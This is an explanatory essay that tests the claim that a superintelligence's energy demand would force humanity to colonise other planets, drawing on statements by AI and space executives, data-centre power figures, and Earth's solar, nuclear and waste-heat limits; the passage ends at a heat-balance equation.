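# Would a superintelligence's energy needs force humanity to colonise planets?

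## The claim, its premises and who has made it

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It would run on computers, which need electricity. Several heads of AI and space companies expect the amount needed to become enormous. Some of them forecast that, to meet the demand, data centres and power stations will spread over the Earth's surface and then into orbit, onto the Moon or around the Sun. It can seem to follow that humanity itself will have to colonise other planets.

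In its strongest form, the argument starts with a feedback loop in which more computing makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more valuable work, and that value pays for more computing. Chips improve, but as computing gets cheaper, people use so much more of it that total energy use still rises, which economists call a rebound effect. Energy use therefore compounds, and anything that keeps compounding eventually passes a fixed limit. The Earth has such limits because it intercepts a fixed amount of sunlight and can shed only so much heat while staying cool enough to live on. The conclusion is that once energy use reaches the Earth's limit, growth can continue only elsewhere, and people will have to follow their machines to other planets.

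### Terms and units

AI uses electricity in training, the computation that builds a model, and in inference, the computation that runs the finished model for users or for agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). Inference continues after training ends, for as long as anybody uses the model, and it grows with the number of copies running. A forecast of ever-rising demand can therefore be based on inference even if training runs stop growing.

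Power is the rate at which something uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of energy. The distinction between power and energy matters for the Earth's limits because a stock of fuel holds a limited amount of energy, which people can use quickly or slowly, whereas sunlight arrives at a fixed power.

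Almost all the energy anyone uses ends up as waste heat. A chip turns practically every joule it draws into heat, which fans or water carry out of the building and the planet must eventually radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) explain in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that coal and nuclear fusion add heat to what the Sun delivers, and the planet has to get warmer before it can radiate the surplus away. Solar panels mostly divert energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. Heat and supply therefore both limit energy use on Earth, and a perfect fusion reactor would solve only the supply problem.

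Writers on this subject often measure civilisations on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in a 1964 paper on how extraterrestrial civilisations might transmit information. A Type I civilisation controls the energy supply of its planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. Kardashev calculated that energy use growing by 1% a year would bring a civilisation to Type II in 3,200 years, after about 46 doublings. A Type II civilisation is usually pictured as using a Dyson sphere, an idea the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960. A solid shell around a star would be unstable, so the practical version is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors in orbit.

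The US communications regulator, the FCC, defined the Kardashev scale in a footnote to *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) because SpaceX had described its proposed satellites as a first step towards Type II. The scale ranks civilisations only by the power they use, so one could reach Type II with all its members on a single planet, or settle ten planets and remain far below Type I.

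The table lists the amounts of power most relevant to the claim. The figures for humanity, sunlight and the Sun come from converting the annual energy totals that Nachtrieb and Smith use to power. Humanity's figure is for primary energy, which is all the energy people take from fuels and natural flows, including electricity.

| | Power | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | about 20 W | |
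| A large data centre | about 1 GW | 50 million |
| Humanity's primary energy | about 20 TW | 20,000 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 173,000 TW | about 8,700 |
| The Sun's whole output | about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | about 2.2 billion |

Humanity would have to double its energy use about 13 times to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and then double it another 31 times to match the Sun's output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could speed up economic growth many times over, puts humanity's current use at around 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. All eight billion human brains together run on roughly 160 GW, less than 1% of humanity's primary energy, so human-level thought does not inherently take much power, however much a superintelligence might need.

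### Who has said what

The best-known statement comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. The journalist Cade Metz quoted him in *Genius Makers*, a 2021 history of modern AI, and David Stairs, founding editor of the Design-Altruism-Project, reprints the passage from pages 299 and 300. Sutskever thought it "fairly likely" that before very long data centres and power stations would cover "the entire surface of the Earth". He reasoned that a data centre full of AIs much smarter than humans would be so valuable that its owner would first ask them, "Can you please go and build another one?" His prediction is about incentives, and in the passage he doesn't estimate how much power the data centres would need or mention space or people leaving Earth.

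Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said something similar on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The Daily Grail's *Future Slop*, a hostile commentary, prints a long extract. Altman had just visited a site of about 1 GW under construction in Abilene, Texas, and he guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". He also suggested that the data centres might go into space, or that people might build "a big Dyson sphere around the solar system" (he was speaking loosely, since a Dyson sphere surrounds a star). He twice said that he did not know. He asserted "with conviction" only that the world needs far more processing power.

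In the same interview, Altman also argued for fusion, which he expected to make power "pretty limitless on earth". If he is right, a shortage of power would not drive anyone off the planet, and only the heat limit would remain. He has also called data centres in space "ridiculous" at current launch costs, according to Frontier Voices, a site that summarises the views of AI leaders. People who cite Altman for the claim that AI must leave the Earth are relying on speculative remarks.

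Elon Musk is much firmer. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, and he published a letter explaining why. He wrote that even in the short term, Earth-based power could not meet AI's demand for electricity without "hardship on communities and the environment", as quoted in Scientific American. In the long term, according to the text in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale". Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI* (2026) quotes the letter's plan to build satellites on the Moon and launch them into deep space, adding 500 to 1,000 TW of capacity each year, to use "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At 1,000 TW a year, the satellites would pass humanity's present energy use in about a week, but would need some 3.8 billion years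 to reach 1% of the Sun's output unless the rate of building kept multiplying.

Musk does want people on other planets, but his letter links that goal to AI through money. He writes that orbital data centres would "fund and enable" bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars. He wants that civilisation as insurance against existential catastrophe, which SpaceX's prospectus treats as certain for a species that lives only on Earth, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents*. This argument does not depend on how much electricity AI uses.

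Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, also expects computing to move into space, but he doesn't think people will need to live there. In Turin in October 2025, he predicted that data centres of about a gigawatt would be built in space within 20 years, because the Sun shines there around the clock. Boyle (2025) reports that he presented this as the cheapest way to get the power. Bezos also expects millions of people to be living in space by about 2045, but he said they would mostly be there "because they want to". Robots would do the work, he said, and "We don't need people to live in space" (Fortune, 2025).

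Omar Shams, an AI engineer at Google and former theoretical physicist, makes the fullest step-by-step case for leaving the Earth in *The Moon Should Be a Computer* (2025). He starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI performance improves with the logarithm of the computing used. Each equal gain in performance therefore requires multiplying the amount of computing, so continued equal gains require exponential growth. A sceptic would see this as a reason to stop pursuing those gains. Shams expects energy demand to double or quadruple every decade, and he holds that a hundredfold rise in humanity's energy use would make the Earth uninhabitable through waste heat alone. At those rates, the hundredfold rise would take between 33 and 66 years. He grants that chips are becoming more efficient but notes that the gains have slowed and that physics limits how little energy a computation can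 use.

Shams proposes sending robots to mine the Moon, make chips from its silicon and cover half of it with processors and solar panels. He avoids low Earth orbit because he fears that colliding debris would make it unusable. He estimates that the Moon could then sustain a billion times the computing of Colossus, an xAI cluster that he puts at 150 megawatts. A billion such clusters would draw 150,000 TW, but the whole Moon intercepts only about 13,000 TW of sunlight, so his estimate requires far more efficient chips. Whether or not it holds, he wants to send machines to the Moon, which is not a planet, so that people can stay on a habitable Earth.

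Most of these speakers sell AI, rockets or both. Cosmic Log's report on the merger quotes an editor at The Information, a technology publication, who had "no question" that the move was financially motivated. Smith, who co-wrote the growth model above, works for Blue Origin. These interests don't make the forecasts false, but they do make the statements better evidence of what the companies plan, or want investors to believe they plan, than of what physics requires. SpaceX's own filing is more cautious than its founder's statements. In it, RTÉ reports, the company warns that orbital AI and settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technologies and may never make money.

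### The six premises

To get from rising electricity bills to people on Mars, the argument needs six premises.

1. The demand premise: the amount of computing that AI does keeps growing.
2. The efficiency premise: savings in the energy per computation do not offset that growth.
3. The limit premise: energy use reaches what the Earth can supply, or the heat it can shed.
4. The exit premise: the only way out at that point is to leave the Earth.
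5. The planet premise: leaving the Earth for energy means settling other planets.
6. The people premise: people go too, and not only machines.

The demand and efficiency premises are linked because the power AI draws is the number of computations per second multiplied by the energy each one takes. If computing grows tenfold and the energy per computation falls to a tenth, power use stays the same. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) estimates that AI's technical efficiency improves by roughly a factor of four each year. At that pace, power use would rise only if computing more than quadrupled every year. Lovins also recalls a 1999 forecast by the US coal industry that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, which proved far too high. AI may behave differently from the office computers of the 1990s, so this failure does not refute current forecasts, but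 it shows how far off a projection can be when either factor is wrong.

Even if power use keeps rising, the limit premise can still fail, because growth may level off somewhere in the wide gap between 20 TW and the Earth's ceiling, or take a very long time to cross it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* accepts that physical limits must eventually stop economic growth, but concludes that they are too remote to block an AI-driven boom this century.

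The exit premise holds only if something prevents growth from stopping when the planet is full. Growth could stop either because electricity becomes expensive near a limit and buyers drop the least valuable uses, or because governments cap the total. The premise is easy to overlook because leaving seems like the natural response to a full planet.

Even if nothing stops the growth and the machines leave Earth, a planet is an odd place to look for energy. Sunlight is available in open space without landing anywhere, and a satellite in a suitable orbit has no night. Musk's data centres, Bezos's data centres and a Dyson swarm all consist of hardware in orbit, so building them would mean leaving Earth for energy without settling a planet. Builders might take a planet apart for raw material, but that would be mining rather than colonisation.

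The people premise fails in the future Bezos describes, where robots do any work and humans travel if they want to.

The argument fails if any one of its six premises is false. The probability of its conclusion is therefore the probability of the demand premise, times that of the efficiency premise given demand, and so on through all six. Someone who gave each premise 80%, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion about 26%. This figure covers only colonisation forced by a superintelligence's energy needs. People might also settle Mars for adventure, for science or as Musk's insurance policy, but that would not support the claim.

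### Forced or merely attracted

"Force" is also a much stronger word than most of the speakers' statements support. If orbit becomes the cheapest place for a data centre, companies will be attracted to build there, but a tax or a rise in launch prices could bring them back. Humanity would be forced off Earth only if it found every alternative here, including using less energy, impossible or unbearable. Bezos talks about cost, and Sutskever about value. Musk comes nearest to claiming necessity, but even his statement about the near term is based on hardship to communities and the environment, which people weigh against other things. Grist, an environmental magazine, quoted Altman's guess about a world covered in data centres and wrote in the next sentence that this outcome is not inevitable.

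The word "need" causes similar trouble, because a need depends on a goal. A system that outthinks every human while running on 1 GW is already a superintelligence, and it does not need more power to remain one. It would need more to run extra copies of itself, work faster or take on bigger problems. Whether it would keep wanting those things without end depends on its goals. Some researchers think it would, because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as energy and matter.

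In a grimmer reading of the claim, people are forced out directly. If Sutskever's forecast came true literally, data centres and power stations would cover the land where people now live and grow food, and the waste heat might make the rest of the planet unbearably hot. Humanity would then have to leave. This would be real compulsion, but it assumes that whoever controls the machines would rather move eight billion people than move the machines, which need no air or food and travel far more easily. It is also hard to see why anyone willing to let the Earth become uninhabitable would build the ships people needed to leave.

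## Measured power use of AI today

The demand and efficiency premises concern quantities that researchers can already estimate for today's AI. Most AI companies don't publish how much electricity their models use, so researchers have few meter readings and rely instead on sales of chips and servers, company reports, building permits and satellite images. These sources are good enough to establish the scale of AI's power use, though different methods can give quite different totals.

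### The world total

The most widely used figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that use by "AI-focused" data centres, which hold many servers with specialised AI chips, rose by 50%. Total world electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) divides the 485 TWh into 155 TWh for AI-focused centres and 330 TWh for the rest, which handle services such as email, video streaming and online banking.

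A year has 8,760 hours, so 485 TWh a year is an average of about 55 GW. The AI-focused share averages about 18 GW.

The IEA bases its estimate mainly on shipments of servers, since these are the main equipment using electricity in a data centre. Company reports provide a partial check. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in their data centres in 2024, but the agency had to infer Amazon's share from its water use.

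S&P Global, a financial data company, puts the 2025 total at 788 TWh, about 60% higher than the IEA's figure. Our World in Data attributes between half and two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P includes. The rest probably comes from a difference in method, because S&P starts from the capacity of installed data centres and assumes how heavily their owners use them.

### Capacity and consumption

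Capacity is the power that equipment would draw if all of it ran at full power at once, while consumption is the energy it uses over a period. A 2-kilowatt kettle used for an hour a day has a capacity of 2,000 watts but draws only 83 watts on average. News reports often give a data centre's capacity, which makes its electricity use look larger than it is.

The best-known estimate of AI's power capacity, from the research institute Epoch AI, is that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch's researchers used financial documents to estimate how many chips of each type the five largest designers had sold, and multiplied each number by the chip's rated power, which is the most it can draw. They then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and losses in power supply, so the chips alone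 account for about 12 GW.

Epoch's 30 GW is compatible with the 18 GW average that follows from the IEA's data. Epoch's figure is for the end of 2025, after a year of fast growth, and includes chips that buyers had received but not yet switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one or two quarters before chips are switched on. With a one-quarter delay, the average capacity in operation during 2025 was about 18 GW if capacity doubled over the year, or about 22 GW if it grew by half. A capacity of 18 GW would leave almost no room for idle chips, so the match is not exact, but both estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for sales of individual chips that mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction.

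Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a July overview for Epoch, Ostrovsky (2026) put AI's worldwide power use at "tens of gigawatts" and wrote that data centres' power requirements had been roughly doubling every year. If that continued, AI capacity would be near 60 GW at the end of 2026.

### The largest sites

Single sites have now passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these as the three largest in November:

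| Site | Main user or owner | Capacity of the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, in an Amazon facility | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI division | 946 MW |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW |

These numbers leave out cooling. Adding Epoch's usual allowance for it would bring New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average.

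When Epoch knows the number and type of chips at a site, it multiplies the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. Elsewhere it infers the capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, which is less reliable. It expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

In September 2026, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier found in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that the record capacity of a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The IEA tracked 21 very large American sites by satellite and found that their combined capacity had tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW, doubling about every eleven months.

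Computing capacity has grown even faster than power use because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024) in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026.

The ten-month doubling tracks only the largest site at any moment, so it is a poor guide to AI's total energy use. A company can break the record by putting equipment in one place that it would previously have spread over several. The IEA estimates that energy use by all AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, much less than the 130% a year implied by the ten-month doubling. The period since mid-2024 also covers fewer than three doublings.

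Lists of planned projects are worse evidence than measured use. By January 2026, large electricity users in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked the grid operator for more than 230 GW of connections, but the state's grid has never met demand above 85 GW. The IEA expects developers to build only a limited and uncertain share of what they have applied for.

### Training, experiments and inference

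OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its electrical capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that capacity at about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI has around a billion users, so its total capacity was about 2 watts per user, a tenth of the power a human brain uses.

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced finished models. Ostrovsky reports the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with final runs taking less than a quarter of research computing at all three companies. If that share still held in 2025, final training took less than an eighth of OpenAI's total computing.

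A single training run uses a small share of the electricity that AI data centres use worldwide. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a large model that xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 TWh. According to Our World in Data, that is 0.2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used that year.

The IEA concludes that the balance of AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively" from training to inference. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's even split, but OpenAI is a developer with an unusually large research programme. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running models that others had trained, and systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. AI's power use today therefore depends heavily on how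 many people and programs use AI, and for what, and most of it does not go to building more intelligent models.

### Energy per task

A short exchange with a chatbot takes very little energy. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a microwave oven for about a second. Altman gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain how he got it. A Microsoft team calculated the same figure for large models, starting from the hardware. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

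Heavier tasks use far more. The IEA compared several kinds, counting only the electricity that the AI chips use:

| Task | Energy | Multiple of the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer from a medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh | 1 |
| Text answer from a large model | 0.31 Wh | 6 |
| Agent request | 1.14 Wh | 23 |
| Text answer with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | 150 |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 Wh | 1,000 |

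"Reasoning" here means that the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In an agent request, the model plans a job, calls on other software and checks the results. Every row in the table except the one for the large model uses the same publicly downloadable model, so the thousandfold range comes from how people use the model, not its size.

The agent figures are rough because the IEA did not measure them directly. It scaled them up from the energy and length of ordinary answers, assuming that an agent makes four to six calls to the model in turn. An agent that works for hours makes many more. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* roughly doubles the chip-only figures to allow for the rest of the data centre, so an agent request with reasoning would take about 100 Wh.

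The difference between chatbots and agents matters a great deal for the demand premise. The IEA calculated that 10 billion chatbot queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, which is less than 1% of what data centres use. In slides from June 2026, the IEA adds that the electricity data centres now use could produce more simple text than the world's adults could read in a year. If AI only answered questions for people to read, its energy use would eventually level off because people have limited time to read.

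This limit does not apply to agents, because they can work without anyone watching. At 100 Wh each, about four billion agent requests a day, or one for every two people on Earth, would use as much electricity as all AI-focused data centres did in 2025. If everyone made 100 such requests a day, they would use about 29,000 TWh a year, or more than 90% of the electricity the world now generates. Efficiency gains would cut that figure, perhaps very quickly, but the calculation shows how AI could come to need far more power even if no single task used an excessive amount.

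### Why the total rises as tasks get cheaper

AI's total energy use has kept rising despite large gains in efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, faster than efficiency has improved for any other energy technology on record. Google reported that the energy used per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold over the 12 months to May 2025.

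If the energy per task falls to a tenth and people run five times as many tasks, total use halves, and the rebound effect has cancelled only part of the saving. If they run fifteen times as many, total use rises by half. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. Whether it happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the cost of a task falls in proportion to its energy use, total energy use rises when a 1% fall in cost leads people to run more than 1% more tasks.

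A tenfold fall in energy per AI task and a 50% rise in AI's total energy use in 2025 would imply fifteen times as many tasks, if the mix of tasks stayed the same. Major AI providers reported only about three times as many users, so either each user ran about five times as many tasks, or people moved to heavier ones such as reasoning and agent work. The IEA describes both trends. This calculation is approximate because AI-focused data centres also run systems that don't handle prompts and may not have become more efficient at the same rate.

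Lovins estimates that efficiency improves fourfold each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, so a fourfold drop in energy per computation across that stock would have reduced AI's power use. Power use rose, so energy per computation cannot have fallen fourfold. Much of the gain in energy per task has come from software that needs fewer computations for the same result, and users and developers have used those savings to do more computing.

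The efficiency premise has held recently, since even enormous savings did not reduce total use. The savings' share in causing the growth is harder to determine because AI also became much better over the same period. Ostrovsky attributes the growth to larger, more capable models and the customers they attracted. Some of those customers would have come even if the energy per task had stayed the same. Companies also build data centres ahead of demand with investors' money, so some of the new capacity reflects expected sales.

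A strong rebound also doesn't have to last. Falling prices would probably stop increasing demand for simple text answers long before those answers used much of the world's electricity. Demand for agents could also level off once they had done most of the work worth paying for, but at a much higher level, and nobody knows where that level is. But shortages held growth back in 2025. The IEA reports waits of two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines, and expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. Buyers may well have wanted more computing than they could get. The agency still expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double by 2030, but a few years of growth under these conditions are weak evidence about demand decades from now.

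### Local strain and the global share

AI's power use is already a serious matter in some places. Data centres of all kinds use about 5% of electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. This somewhat supports Musk's warning about hardship for communities, though the evidence on electricity prices is mixed. Ostrovsky notes that American states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. In early 2026, however, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Operators can relieve this strain by building power stations or putting data centres elsewhere on Earth.

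AI still uses a tiny share of humanity's energy. Our World in Data estimates that in 2025 it used about 0.5% of the world's electricity and between 0.1% and 0.2% of its primary energy. All data centres averaged 55 GW, about 0.3% of the 20 TW that humanity uses. Including the fuel that power stations burn to produce that electricity, the share is still below 1%. AI's share would remain small if its capacity doubled again over another year.

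None of the systems behind these figures is a superintelligence. The power a superintelligence would use depends on how much each copy needs and how many copies its owners would run, and nobody has measured either. The total power use of the biggest sites doesn't show how much a single copy needs, because operators often divide each site among many jobs and users. A superintelligence might run on a small part of the New Carlisle site, or its owners might fill thousands of such sites with copies of it.

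## How much power Earth can supply and how much heat it can shed

The world's AI-focused data centres drew about 18 GW on average in 2025. The limit premise holds only if demand grows enough to reach the most power Earth can supply or the most waste heat it can shed. Fairly simple physics gives a rough estimate of both limits. They are connected because some power sources heat the planet much more than others.

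### From sunlight to electricity

Earth intercepts 173,000 TW of sunlight. Clouds and air reflect a little over a fifth of it and absorb almost a quarter, which leaves about 94,000 TW at the surface. Most of that falls on the oceans. Floating panels already work on lakes and reservoirs, but on the open sea they would face storms and salt and need long cables, so the 27,000 TW that falls on land is a safer starting point. Good panels turn about 25% of the light into electricity. A panel with a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about a third, though stacking several materials raises the limit.

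| | Power |
|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 173,000 TW |
| Sunlight that reaches the surface | 94,000 TW |
| Sunlight that reaches land | 27,000 TW |
| Electricity from panels on all land | 6,800 TW |
| Electricity from panels on 10% of land | 680 TW |
| Electricity from panels on 1% of land | 68 TW |

Farming takes up about a third of the world's land, and forests cover more than a quarter. Deserts, bare rock and other barren ground make up about a fifth. It is therefore physically possible for solar panels to supply up to several hundred terawatts without touching farms or forests, but they would cover a large part of the world's deserts. Even 1% of the world's land would yield more than three times the 20 TW that humanity now uses in all forms.

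These totals assume that panels cover the ground completely and that somebody uses every watt they produce. A data centre that runs day and night needs more land. In Patel's podcast interview *China is killing the US on energy*, Casey Handmer, a former NASA engineer whose company, Terraform Industries, works on making fuel from solar electricity, estimated what a 1 MW data centre in Texas would need to have power 99.99% of the time. Panels there produce about a quarter of their rated capacity, averaged over day and night, so to average 1 MW, the site needs 4 MW of panels, on about 4 acres. To get through dark spells in winter, the owner would install 2.5 times as many panels, on 10 acres in total, and add batteries that can run the site for 24 hours.

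Handmer's figure of one megawatt per acre, or 247 watts per square metre, would require practically no space between the panels, because a panel with 25% efficiency produces about 250 watts per square metre in full sun. Existing solar farms leave wide gaps so that the rows don't shade each other, so they commonly need about three times as much land for the same capacity. The table gives the area for both layouts.

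| Continuous power | At 10 acres per MW | Share of world's land | At 30 acres per MW | Share of world's land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 40,000 km² | 0.03% | 120,000 km² | 0.08% |
| 10 TW | 400,000 km² | 0.3% | 1.2 million km² | 0.8% |
| 100 TW | 4 million km² | 3% | 12 million km² | 8% |

In the denser layout, AI's 18 GW would take about 730 km², slightly less than the area of New York City. One terawatt would take an area the size of Switzerland, 10 TW one the size of California, and 100 TW one nearly as large as the European Union. At 30 acres per megawatt, 100 TW would take about three-quarters as much land as the world's crops do.

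Most of the extra panels are needed only for a few bad weeks a year. Patel cites an estimate that generators supplying a tenth of the power in winter would cut the number of panels by 60%, which would bring Handmer's 10 acres back to 4. Without generators, the panels would produce a large surplus on most days, and Handmer suggests nearby towns could use it.

### Could AI outbid other uses of land?

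Even if there is enough land in principle, AI may have to compete with other users for it. Handmer argues that solar-powered AI could pay more for land than almost any other user. His example is a 5 GW site, which would need 50,000 acres of panels. Patel guesses that its chips would cost about $250 billion, and Handmer puts the land at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, or 0.1% of the total. That implies about $5,000 an acre. At $100,000 an acre, several times the usual price of the best farmland, the land would still cost only 2% as much as the chips.

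Handmer also argues from what an acre could produce. He treats one H100 chip, which draws about a kilowatt with its supporting equipment, as equal to one human brain, so a megawatt would run the equivalent of 1,000 people. He told Patel that an acre would therefore supply "a thousand humans' worth of cognition", but by his own figures a megawatt takes 10 acres, so an acre would supply a hundred. Equating a chip with a brain is also guesswork. But an acre could support far fewer than a hundred people's work and still be worth more as a solar farm than as a wheat field.

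The reasoning is sound for a single developer choosing a single site, but weaker when applied to the whole world. Developers have little reason to buy farmland while empty desert is still for sale. The value of an extra acre also falls as the number of AIs grows. Handmer himself expects competition between AI companies to push the price of their output down towards the cost of producing it, and Patel says extra thinking may eventually be worth less and less.

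Rising food prices would also slow the loss of farmland. People cut other spending before they stop eating, so as farmland shrank, food would become more expensive and the remaining fields more valuable. But the poorest people could go hungry long before farmers could outbid data centres. Governments would have strong reasons to step in, and they already control land use in ways that money does not easily overcome. Handmer complains that in the United States, an environmental review can delay a solar project on private desert land for four years.

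Companies have also been slow to follow Handmer's advice. Patel pointed out that the firms spending the money were choosing natural gas. Handmer replied that they cared about getting power quickly and hardly about its price, and that manufacturers had already sold nearly all the turbines they could make before about 2030. If he is right, gas will give way to solar as projects get larger. That would make Earth's surface more crowded, but it would also show that AI could grow to hundreds of times its present size on Earth.

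### Fuel for fission and fusion

Nuclear power takes far less land than solar and works at night, but it is limited by the stock of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith list the energy in the main fuels in exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is a billion billion joules. Using one terawatt for a year takes 31.5 EJ, and humanity uses about 633 EJ a year. Dividing the energy in each fuel by 633 EJ gives the number of years it could supply all of humanity's energy at today's rate.

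| Fuel | Energy | Time at today's total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 EJ | 910 years |
| Oil | 33,400 EJ | 53 years |
| Natural gas | 27,400 EJ | 43 years |
| Uranium, in present reactors | 5,620 EJ | 9 years |
| Deuterium in seawater | 15.8 trillion EJ | 25 billion years |

The uranium figure greatly understates how much energy fission could supply. Today's reactors split less than 1% of the uranium mined for them. Breeder reactors, which turn most of the rest into usable fuel, could get perhaps 60 times as much energy from each tonne. Several countries have built breeders, which usually cost more than ordinary reactors. Seawater also contains roughly 4 billion tonnes of uranium, nearly 400 times the amount that Nachtrieb and Smith count. If anyone found an affordable way to extract it, breeders could supply humanity's present energy use for about 200,000 years, or run at 1,000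 TW for about 4,000.

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is a fuel for fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain about 46 trillion tonnes of it, based on 33 grams in each cubic metre of seawater. In the full chain of reactions, six deuterium nuclei become two helium nuclei, two protons and two neutrons, and release 43.2 million electronvolts, or 694 billion joules for every two grams of deuterium. The deuterium in a cubic metre of seawater can therefore release as much energy as about 270 tonnes of oil. At 1,000 TW, fifty times what humanity uses now, the oceans' deuterium would last for 500 million years.

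No reactor can yet burn deuterium so completely. Most designs combine it with tritium, another form of hydrogen, because those two fuse at the lowest temperature. Tritium is extremely rare in nature, so a power plant would have to make its own from lithium. The first fusion plants would therefore depend on lithium supplies as well as seawater.

### Where fusion stands in late 2026

Nobody sells electricity from fusion yet. Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has produced net fusion energy. That machine is the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California. In December 2022, its fuel released more energy than the laser beams delivered to the target. But the lasers drew about a hundred times more electricity than the fusion released, so a power plant would have to do far better.

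Shankland's employer, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, hopes to be next with SPARC, a demonstration reactor in Massachusetts. In *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, Trabish (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying in August that SPARC was "about 80% complete", and reports that experts disagree about how soon fusion could become a business. The company had just raised $1 billion, the industry's largest funding round since its own in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). SPARC will not supply electricity. A later plant called ARC is meant to do that, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) set out its physics in five peer-reviewed papers in June.

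Helion, in which Altman has invested, has promised electricity sooner. In 2023 it agreed to start supplying Microsoft in 2028. Łysoń (2026) describes in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* how Washington State gave Helion two licences in 2026 to start work on the generator part of its Orion plant. But in September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion was quietly hedging on when it would sell fusion power. A week later its latest funding round reached $500 million, and Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, described the Microsoft date as uncertain.

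Fusion therefore won't help data centres under construction now. But whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060 makes little difference to how much power Earth can ultimately use. Breeder reactors could provide very large amounts of power even if fusion never arrives.

### How waste heat warms the planet

Abundant nuclear power would still leave the problem of heat. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much an Earth-like planet warms as its inhabitants use more energy. They start from the fact that a planet's temperature holds steady only when its surface gives off as much energy as it receives. For an average square metre of the surface:

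S/4 × (1 − A) + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

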